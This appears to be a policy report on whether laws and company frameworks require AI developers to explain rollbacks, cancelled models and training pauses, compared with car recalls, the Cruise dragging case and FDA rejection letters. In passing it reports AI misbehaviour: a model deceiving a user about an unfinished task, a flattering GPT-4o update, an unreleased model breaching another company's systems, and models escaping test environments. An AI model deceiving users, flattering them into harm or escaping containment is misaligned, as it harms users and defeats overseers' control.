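The EU AI Act (2024) has terms for taking products back, which the state laws lack, but their definitions differ from ordinary usage. Under Article 3, a "recall" is any measure that aims to get an AI system that customers already have returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. A "withdrawal" is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 for everyone in June, after the export control order, would count as a recall under the Act, although most people would call it a withdrawal.

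These terms matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. If a high-risk system does not comply with the rules, Article 20 requires its provider to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the businesses using the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities what was wrong and what action it took. This is close to a duty to explain a rollback, but only to customers and regulators, not to the public.

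Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but ten after a death and two in the most urgent cases. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

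The postponement makes little difference to the cases here, because models such as GPT-6 and Claude fall under separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it probably covers Claude models that SB 53 does not. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

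The Code of Practice for general-purpose models (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule is better than California's single report, due within 15 days, because a company seldom knows the cause of a failure in the first week.

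The Code also covers decisions not to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a passage that requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model being assessed has not reached. If a signatory finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model. But the Code doesn't require the signatory to announce that decision publicly. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model when they put it on the market, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

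### Three cases under these rules

If OpenAI had released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2027, with all three state laws in force and the model above the threshold, the laws would still not have required it to explain the rollback. The update might have needed a transparency report if it was a substantial modification, but the developer's own framework determines what counts as one. Restoring the old version would not have required a report, because users had already had access to it.

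The user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication wouldn't have triggered an incident report either. Even a death would count only if it resulted from stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe, and a model that encourages someone to stop taking medication is still under its developer's control in the ordinary sense. The EU's rules are broader. If the flattery led to serious harm to someone's health, even indirectly, OpenAI would have to report this confidentially to the AI Office and describe the rollback as a corrective measure, but nobody would have to tell the other users.

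The state laws didn't require OpenAI to explain publicly why it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it never deployed the model. But if OpenAI's staff used the model in their own work and the company assessed whether this could lead to a catastrophe, it had to send California a confidential summary of that assessment. The summary would cover the risk of using the model internally, and OpenAI wouldn't have to add that it had cancelled the release or why.

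The model's deception does not appear to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI described it as a result from evaluations, and the definition excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. The deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and hiding an unfinished task from a user falls far short of that. The case for a report would be much stronger if the model had deceived OpenAI's monitors during ordinary work.

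In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass the computing threshold. The AI Office might therefore know that a model exists before it comes out. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a company that cancels a model could reasonably argue that most of the rules never applied to that model.

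None of these laws required OpenAI to publicly explain its two-week training pause after the Hugging Face breach, because a pause doesn't trigger disclosure under any of them. The breach itself could have required a confidential report, but California decided that it didn't. New York and Illinois would probably decide the same way after January 1, since their laws use the same definition, though with a shorter deadline.

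The breach is more likely to count as a reportable incident in the EU, where the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches and the report could include the pause as a corrective measure. OpenAI might argue that the breach doesn't count because an unreleased model played the key part. Anthropic's pause that summer raises the same issues, and Anthropic also had no duty to tell the public during or after the pause.

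The laws mostly apply to releases and incidents, not to other decisions. The main exception is the quarterly summary of internal risks, which can cover a model that is never released, but only if the developer uses it internally and assesses it for catastrophic risk. None of the laws requires developers to explain those other decisions to the public. The laws also cover fewer incidents than the word suggests, since the most serious known incident of 2026 didn't count as one in California.

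New York could require more disclosure without a new law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* authorises the new office to consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The wording is broad enough that the office might try to cover cancelled models, though a developer would probably challenge a rule so far from the law's main concerns.

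From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits and publish each report within 30 days, with permitted redactions. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the rules and the reason for it, which should expose a company that releases a model its framework would have stopped. If the company cancels the model instead, it has followed its framework and the auditor has no deviation to describe. The report must also assess internal controls, so a thorough auditor might mention the cancellation as evidence that they work.

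### What the companies have promised

A developer could close much of this gap by promising in its safety framework to announce every missed threshold. The state laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the promise would be enforceable, at least until the company revised the document.

Many of the frameworks include promises to stop developing or deploying a model under certain conditions, but few include promises to announce it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Meta's policy, for example, committed the company to stop developing a model if it reached the policy's critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. METR lists nine elements that the policies tend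 to share, such as thresholds, security measures and the timing of tests, but announcing a halt isn't among them.

The disclosures that companies do promise are usually about going ahead with a model. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge publicly that it had done so. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. That could cover a model Google had held back, but Google would be informing officials rather than the public.

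The same pattern goes back to the origin of these policies. METR's first post about them, in 2023, suggested an escape clause for a careful company whose rivals were rushing ahead. The company could carry on, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. METR didn't suggest a similar statement for a company that stopped, perhaps because companies seemed unlikely to keep quiet about something that reflected well on them. But Anthropic disclosed its pause in the summer of 2026 only after the pause had ended, which suggests that a company might not announce a pause when it happens.

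*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by the employee who led Anthropic's February 2026 revision, quotes that early advice and explains why the company moved away from promising to pause. The post argues that these policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on, and that a pause by one company was never a core goal. Under the old policy, Anthropic was heading for security requirements that it probably could not have met without stopping for years while its competitors continued.

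The post also describes a problem for any rule about missed thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a strong enough case that one of its models was low-risk. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The post calls this a "grey zone" and predicts that companies will spend a long time in it. A company in this position can't truthfully announce that a model is dangerous, but it could announce that it can't show the model is safe. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it said it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra.

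The February revision replaced some of the old commitments with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and a move toward external review. Regular reports could give the public more information than a commitment to pause that the company might never invoke. But with a firm threshold, outsiders can tell when a company should have stopped, and can ask about it if the company says nothing.

### What may change

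Developers and officials have both asked for stronger rules since the summer's incidents. In August OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state published recommendations that would widen incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

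The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that count is right, the state would receive many more reports under a wider definition. Testing during training would also give an independent body results for models that are never released. These are recommendations, though, and the summary includes nothing about telling the public about cancelled models.

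At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, a day after OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might well learn why a company cancelled a model, but Reuters mentions no requirement to tell the public.

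According to Amodei, the accord also advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with much the same access as employees. He wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. He notes in his essay that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for "commercially released models". Embedded evaluators could also see unreleased models, so requiring them would show an outsider more of what a company had held back than a risk assessment at launch would.

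Congress has three major proposals before it, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much the government would learn about a model before its release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
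- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator refused, it would know the reason, since the decision would be its own. A developer that cancelled a model before applying might leave no record.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could find out about a cancellation even if the developer never applied to release the model, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

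All three would give officials more information than they have now. Whether the public learned more would depend on what the regulator was required to publish. The regulator might not publish much by choice, given that records on the White House's testing framework have been withheld.

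## How do product recalls explain themselves?

When an American carmaker finds a safety defect in cars it has sold, it must write down what went wrong, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the report. This process is legally a recall even if the carmaker fixes every car with a software update and none goes back to a garage. Some of these software recalls look a lot like a model rollback.

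### What a carmaker must report

The rules are in Part 573 of the federal transport regulations, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). A manufacturer has five working days to report after it determines that a defect affects safety. It must at least identify the vehicles and describe the defect by then, and it can add other details within five working days of confirming them. A full report includes:

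- how many vehicles may have the defect, and what percentage probably do;
- how the maker decided which vehicles to include, and how they differ from similar ones it left out;
- the risk to safety;
- a chronology of the events behind the decision, including warranty claims and reports from the field, with dates;
- the remedy, and when the maker will tell owners and dealers about it.

A car can also fail a federal safety standard, such as the one for rear-view cameras. The law calls this a noncompliance. The maker must report the test results it considered and the date of each test that indicated a problem. On the five levels of disclosure, a defect report reaches level 3 and a noncompliance report should reach level 4. Both reports must describe the remedy, which is the closest a recall comes to level 5.

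Makers also have to correct the report when they learn more. They then file at least eight quarterly and three annual reports on how many vehicles they have fixed, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). They write to owners by first-class mail, and regulations prescribe the wording on the envelope.

The main report doesn't take long to write. NHTSA expects about 976 of these reports a year from 240 manufacturers, and estimates that each takes 40 hours at one of the 17 largest carmakers and 4 hours at any other manufacturer. The engineering investigation takes much longer, but a company has to do most of that work anyway to fix the fault.

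### Tesla's rollback of October 2021

In late September 2021, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped them detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark. On October 12, NHTSA (2021) asked the company which incidents had led to the update, whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, the technical or legal basis for that decision. NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a manufacturer that uses a remote update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk must also file a recall notice. Without this rule, a carmaker could fix a dangerous fault remotely without telling anyone it had existed, as an AI developer still can in most cases.

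Eleven days later Tesla released a faulty update of its own. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives the sequence almost hour by hour:

- **Saturday, October 23:** Late in the day, Tesla sent version 2021.36.5.2 to owners who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" software.
- **Sunday:** Owners reported false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others it switched off the warnings and automatic emergency braking, went back to earlier software, or both. By evening its engineers could reproduce the fault and had written a fix.
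- **Monday:** After testing overnight, Tesla began sending out the corrected version and turned the safety features back on.
- **Tuesday:** It decided that this was a recall.
- **Friday, October 29:** It filed the report.

The report also explains the cause. Each car has two computer chips, one of which sleeps in certain parking modes. When that chip woke up, the new software could break the connection between the two, making the neural networks that process video run less consistently. The car could then misjudge the speed of other vehicles and brake for a collision that wasn't going to happen. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It counted 11,704 affected cars, and all but 17 had the corrected software by Friday. In December Tesla raised the count to 11,728.

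Tesla filed this six days after the fault reached drivers. OpenAI had no legal duty to explain its GPT-4o rollback but published its long post in eight days, so a company can be nearly as quick voluntarily. But Anthropic took 43 and 50 days to publish its two postmortems, and OpenAI never published more than a sentence about rolling back o4-mini. A legal duty would probably matter most in cases like these, where users find the fault hard to prove or never hear about it.

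OpenAI's post was better in that it explained how its testing had missed the problem. Tesla didn't explain this, even though owners noticed the fault by the next morning, and Part 573 doesn't require manufacturers to. Companies tend to answer the questions on a form, so an equivalent form for AI should include one about how testing missed the fault.

The five-day deadline also allows more delay than it seems to, because it starts only when the company determines that it has a noncompliance. On April 10, 2026, Tesla's engineers learned that the rear-view image on one of its engineering cars had appeared late. They stopped the release of the new software that day and started sending out a fix the next. But Tesla didn't determine that it had a noncompliance until April 27. It filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) on May 4, the last day the rule allowed and 24 days after it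 had stopped the release. The report covers 218,868 cars, whose screens could stay blank for up to 11 seconds when the federal standard allows two, and the box for the cause is empty.

The reporting period starts when the company decides that a product is defective, so a company can delay reporting by delaying that decision. NHTSA tries to limit this by counting from when the manufacturer knew or should have known about the problem. A rule for AI would need a similar standard, because developers seldom reveal when they decided to hold a model back.

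### Software that works as intended

Some recalls concern software that worked as intended. In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its test users a "rolling stop" function, which let the car pass certain stop signs without fully stopping. The function was in use for 15 months. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company met with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and on January 20 it "voluntarily" decided to recall the cars and disable the function.

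Two larger recalls also followed pressure from the regulator. Fortune (2023) reported that officials had pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 cars because the "Full Self-Driving" software made errors around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the discussions that preceded Tesla's December 2023 recall of every model it had built with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had solved the problem.

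The flattering version of GPT-4o resembles the rolling stop more than the broken connection between two chips, because nothing had malfunctioned. OpenAI had rewarded answers that users liked, and the model learned to give them. NHTSA can deal with such cases because it judges how dangerous a car's behaviour is, whether or not the maker intended it. It can also order a recall if the maker refuses, which presumably encourages makers to recall cars voluntarily. No US agency has the power to order a recall of a chatbot that flatters people.

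### What Cruise left out

Companies that run driverless cars also have to report crashes, whether or not anyone has found a defect. In 2023 a standing order from NHTSA gave them one day to report certain crashes and required an update on the tenth day. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, met both deadlines after its worst accident but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

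On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and General Motors had hired. The firm found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", so they didn't mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

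Cruise's written reports had the same gap. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, but neither the report it filed that day nor the ten-day report mentioned the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3. Reporters saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman. They learned, correctly, that another driver had caused the crash, but not what the Cruise car did next.

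Cruise's account lost credibility because the company had told some agencies more than others. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and on October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permit. That day Cruise wrote on its blog that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. But the California Public Utilities Commission had asked for video on October 5 and received the full version only on October 19. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission called the blog post misleading.

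Three penalties followed:

- The utilities regulator collected $112,500, the most it could. This was $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with a crime. It paid $500,000 and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets them revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

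These add up to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that the injured woman reportedly received in a settlement (SFist, 2024). Cruise's other losses were probably worse. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). Penalties for misleading people about safety can be far larger. Toyota paid $1.2 billion after it admitted misleading customers and NHTSA about cars that accelerated unexpectedly, and it had to accept an independent monitor of its public safety statements (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*).

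Accounts agree on what Cruise left out but differ on its intentions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The firm had interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 205,000 documents, but it worked for the companies it was investigating and didn't interview the regulators.

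The extra reporting is the most relevant part of the settlement for AI. Every 90 days, Cruise had to send NHTSA a summary of its material software updates, the metrics it used to judge safety and their thresholds. It also had to say which results would make it cut back its operations. OpenAI gave the public none of this information when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. However, Cruise had to report this only to the regulator, and only after it had broken the rules. NHTSA has since asked to renew its crash-reporting rules in what it calls a streamlined form.

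### Medicines and household goods

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls of medicines, medical devices and food into three classes. Class I products have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Class II products may cause temporary or reversible harm, or have a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III products are unlikely to harm anyone. Companies start most of these recalls themselves, and the FDA lists them in a weekly enforcement report with the company's name, the product, the quantity, where it was distributed and the reason for the recall.

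The reason may be only a phrase, such as "lack of assurance of sterility", so these entries usually contain much less than a car recall report. But readers can see at once from the class how worried to be. When OpenAI rolled back o4-mini because of "an increase in content flags", users couldn't tell whether the model had been swearing or giving dangerous advice. A severity class would have made that clear without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

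Makers of household goods must report defects sooner than carmakers, but the public may wait longer to hear about them. A company must normally tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Commission must usually give the company 15 days' notice before it releases information that identifies the company's product. It must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair, and let the company comment on it.

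The law protects companies' own hazard reports even more strongly. The Commission generally can't release a report unless the company agrees, the two sides have settled on a remedy, the Commission has started a formal case, or it finds that public health and safety require faster disclosure. So the company has a lot of influence over when a warning appears and how it is worded.

A fair argument for section 6(b) is that an early report may be wrong, and a public warning from a government agency can ruin a harmless product. Companies may also report sooner if they know that the agency won't publish its first suspicions. But people go on using the product while the agency and the company negotiate. In April 2021 the Commission used the health and safety exception to warn parents about Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, which had been involved in a child's death. Peloton objected publicly, then agreed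 to a recall less than three weeks later.

California's SB 53 is closer to section 6(b) than to the car rules, since incident reports go to the state and the public can't request them. It is more restrictive than section 6(b) in one way, because California will publish only anonymised totals, while the Commission's secrecy usually ends with a public recall notice that names the product.

### Do people act on recall notices?

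A recall notice should persuade owners to get the fault fixed. Manufacturers' progress reports show how many did, and the results differed greatly among three Tesla recalls.

| Recall | Remedy | Cars | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False braking, 2021 | Remote update | 11,704 | Over 99.8% four days after the fix |
| Rear-view camera, 2026 | Remote update | 218,868 | Over 99.92% after about three weeks |
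| Loose front seat belts, 2021 | Physical repair | 5,530 | 79% after two years, 89% after four |

The seat belt figures come from Tesla's *Recall Annual Report 21V389* (2025). Four years after Tesla began writing to owners, 603 cars were still unrepaired, even though the danger of a front seat belt that isn't securely attached is easy to understand and Tesla listed no owners as unreachable.

The two software recalls don't show whether notices work, because Tesla had fixed almost all the cars before it wrote to anyone. It planned to send the false-braking letters in late December, two months after the fix. The letters could only inform owners, but that still has some value, since a driver whose car had braked for no apparent reason in October would learn why.

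The seat belt figures are only slightly better evidence. They describe one recall by one company and have no comparison group of owners who weren't sent a letter, so they can't show how many would have noticed the fault or had it repaired at a routine service even without the letter. A carmaker could measure the effect of a notice by sending different versions to randomly chosen owners and comparing how many brought in their cars.

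NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) also relies on experience, not an experiment. More than a dozen carmakers had sent owners many messages about dangerous Takata airbags, and the agency concluded that messages addressed to a particular owner were the most likely to reach and persuade people. It therefore proposed that carmakers also send electronic notices, using each owner's contact details where possible and broader methods such as online campaigns only for owners they can't reach that way. It also wanted recall letters to begin with "URGENT SAFETY RECALL" instead of "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL".

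If NHTSA is right about direct messages, OpenAI should have warned users about the flattering version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT itself as well as on its blog. Fixing a model with published weights depends on what each owner does, as it did with the seat belts. Weights are also harder to recall than cars, because downloaded models aren't registered the way vehicles are, and carmakers use those registrations to trace owners.

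### Would this work for AI models?

Product recalls depend on a legal definition of a defect, a regulator and a countable product. AI models lack some of these features, which are not all equally important.

Federal law's definition of a vehicle defect is weak because it is circular: a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". The system still works because NHTSA and the courts can decide hard cases, and because separate safety standards set exact limits, such as two seconds for a rear-view image to appear.

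A language model's faults are harder to define because even a good model sometimes flatters people or deletes the wrong file. Somebody has to set a limit on how often this can happen and how much harm it can do. A developer's own safety framework could set that limit. If a released model turned out to exceed it, the developer would file something like a noncompliance report, with the test result and the limit. But developers would then have a reason to publish generous or vague limits.

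Another approach is to require an explanation whenever a developer withdraws a model or rolls it back, without anyone having to prove that the model was defective. This rule is simple, and outsiders can often see when it applies. But a developer could avoid it by patching the model instead. The rule wouldn't have covered OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's system prompt on the night of April 27, for example, because OpenAI hadn't yet rolled anything back. NHTSA closed this loophole for cars by treating a safety patch as a recall. An AI rule could do the same, but someone would then have to decide which patches concern safety, which brings back the problem of definition.

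Counting the affected products is easier. Tesla searched its records of which car was running which software, and its first count was off by only 24 cars. The developer of a hosted model could search its request records in much the same way, and Anthropic did something like this for its 2025 postmortem. The exception is a model with published weights, because the developer has no way to count the copies.

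The lack of a regulator is the most serious gap. Without creating a new agency, a law could require developers to publish the date, the affected version and the reason, and a state attorney general could sue over false statements. That would probably be enough to get prompt explanations at level 3. It would do less to prevent explanations like Cruise's, which was accurate but incomplete. Officials caught Cruise because they could demand the video and share information. Without an agency that can demand records, the public would depend on employees who talk to reporters, as it did when the New York Times learned that OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch.

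Recall law also offers little support for a duty to explain delays and cancellations. Part 573 applies only to vehicles that have left the manufacturer's direct control, and the FDA doesn't count it as a recall when a company pulls back a batch that never left its premises. Drug companies' disclosures about medicines that never reached patients follow other rules. Read literally, a test based on control would exclude every hosted model, because the weights never leave the developer's computers. A law could fix that by basing the test on whether customers had used the model.

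Tesla first saw the camera fault on one of its own engineering cars, and it had to file a report only because customers already had the same software. If its engineers had caught the fault before the first customer received that version, they could have fixed it without telling anyone. A similar rule for AI would require OpenAI to explain the GPT-4o rollback but not the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

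The crash-reporting order is different because it applied to Cruise's taxis even though Cruise ran them itself instead of selling them to the public. The taxis could hurt people on public roads who had never agreed to take part. The order fits the Hugging Face breach much better than Part 573 does, because an unreleased model had got into another company's systems.

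## How do drug makers explain products that never reached patients?

Failed drugs leave public records that cancelled AI models don't. When the FDA rejects a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why, and since 2025 it has published many of these letters. If a company abandons a drug earlier, during human trials, it is supposed to give the reason in a public registry. The FDA's letters are detailed and independent, but they come late in a drug's development. Companies write the registry entries themselves.

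### Why the FDA kept its letters private

The FDA sends a complete response letter when it has finished a round of review and can't approve the application in its current form. The letter lists the deficiencies, most of which concern safety, effectiveness or manufacturing, and may recommend ways to fix them. On the five levels of disclosure, it reaches level 3 (the specific fault) and often level 5 (what must change).

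A rejection letter from the FDA doesn't always end a drug project. The agency rejected the depression drug gepirone in 2002 but approved it in 2023, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Similarly, a shelved AI model may still be released later.

For years the FDA treated these letters as confidential commercial information. It even presumed that an application's existence was confidential (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each letter when the agency sent it. Companies objected that rivals would learn from them, and the eye-care company Bausch+Lomb warned that the letters could reveal how it designed its trials. The FDA didn't act on the proposal.

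Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, reconsidered the idea and dropped it. "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", he wrote after leaving, in a post quoted in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Resources were an issue because someone has to go through every letter and black out the trade secrets.

The European Medicines Agency has long had to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* pointed out in 2015. Its assessments are usually public even if the company withdraws its application before the agency reaches an opinion. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, which covers 2021 to 2025, found only a small number of refused or withdrawn applications without a public assessment. The published documents are edited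 and redacted, but many of the same companies sell drugs in both Europe and America, which makes it harder to believe that publication would ruin them.

### What the companies left out

While the letters were private, only FDA staff could compare them with what companies told the public. Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues did so in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the medical journal BMJ. They examined all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They looked for a press release about each one on company websites, through search engines and in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator.

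The researchers split every letter and press release into separate statements and counted how many of the FDA's statements the company had repeated. Suppose a letter mentioned liver damage, a weak trial result and a dirty factory, and the press release mentioned only the factory. That would count as one match out of three.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters with no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
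| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| FDA statements that companies repeated | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about effectiveness that companies repeated | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety that companies repeated | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Requests for a new trial that companies mentioned | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Findings of higher death rates that companies mentioned | 1 of 7 |

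The top two rows add up to 24 letters, so in 39% of cases the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. Companies disclosed requests for new trials more often, probably because these let them say they had a way forward.

Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a critique on a blog about FDA law, objected that the researchers hadn't measured how many of the reasons were material, meaning important enough that investors needed to know them. This is a fair criticism of the 14% figure. The letters contained about 11 statements each, so a company that left out nine minor ones and explained the two that blocked its drug's approval would have scored badly despite disclosing what mattered. Karst and Torrente also noted that the researchers worked for an agency that had wanted to publish the letters for years.

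Companies repeated only slightly more of the statements about safety and effectiveness than of the rest, which suggests they weren't mainly leaving out trivia. Six companies didn't mention higher death rates, which is even harder to defend. Some investors may have learned more from SEC filings, since 7 of the 33 that could be compared with a press release gave more detail from the letter, but patients are less likely to read those filings.

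The study is much better evidence that companies left information out than that they misrepresented it, and it doesn't show that they lied. Lurie said the information they did include was "typically accurate", as quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections* (2015). The FDA went further in 2025, citing the study and writing that companies "often misrepresent" the agency's reasons.

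Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused even to start reviewing an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such refusals. Companies disclosed only 16 of them, and only 5% of the FDA's reasons for them. Most of the reasons were scientific, so the undisclosed ones weren't all about missing paperwork.

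### What happened when the FDA published the letters

On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters under the slogan "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that all of them concerned drugs the FDA had since approved, and that most were already in its public approval files.

The FDA went further that September, releasing 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly. It removed trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but kept the companies' names. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never before had access to letters about drugs the agency hadn't approved. The FDA's database held 458 letters by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs,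 a technology vendor.

Some companies adapted quickly. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter rejecting its rare disease drug when it announced the decision. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that companies seemed to be giving more detail about rejections, but that she hadn't seen a formal quantitative study. Researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison using public documents. Until they do, the evidence that publication has made companies more candid is mostly analysts' impressions.

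The risk of investor lawsuits is at least a plausible mechanism. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton warned clients in *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) that investors could now compare a company's statements with the FDA's and sue over the differences. Hobbs (2026), in the drug industry column *Watchdog Wednesday*, advised companies to write every press release as if investors will soon see the FDA's letter. One of Hobbs's examples is Summit Therapeutics, whose lung cancer drug the FDA turned down in November 2026. Summit announced that the agency wanted proof that patients lived longer, and added that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided it. Before 2025, readers would have had only Summit's account of what the FDA wanted.

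Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace he expected the FDA to write the letters differently once it knew they would become public. Reviewers who expect reporters to read a letter might write more clearly, but they might also be more guarded with the company.

The FDA's policy on publishing drug rejection letters has been unstable. On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. According to FDA Law Blog's *CRL Release Update*, the company wanted notice before the FDA published a letter and a chance to respond, because the agency had been deciding alone what to black out. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reported that the company also complained in the petition that the FDA had left confidential details in earlier letters.

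The FDA stopped publishing complete response letters that month. It resumed on July 10 with 14 letters, the oldest dating from April 23, according to Fierce Biotech. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported another apparent pause in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, but by early December the agency had posted its letter to Summit and another from later in November.

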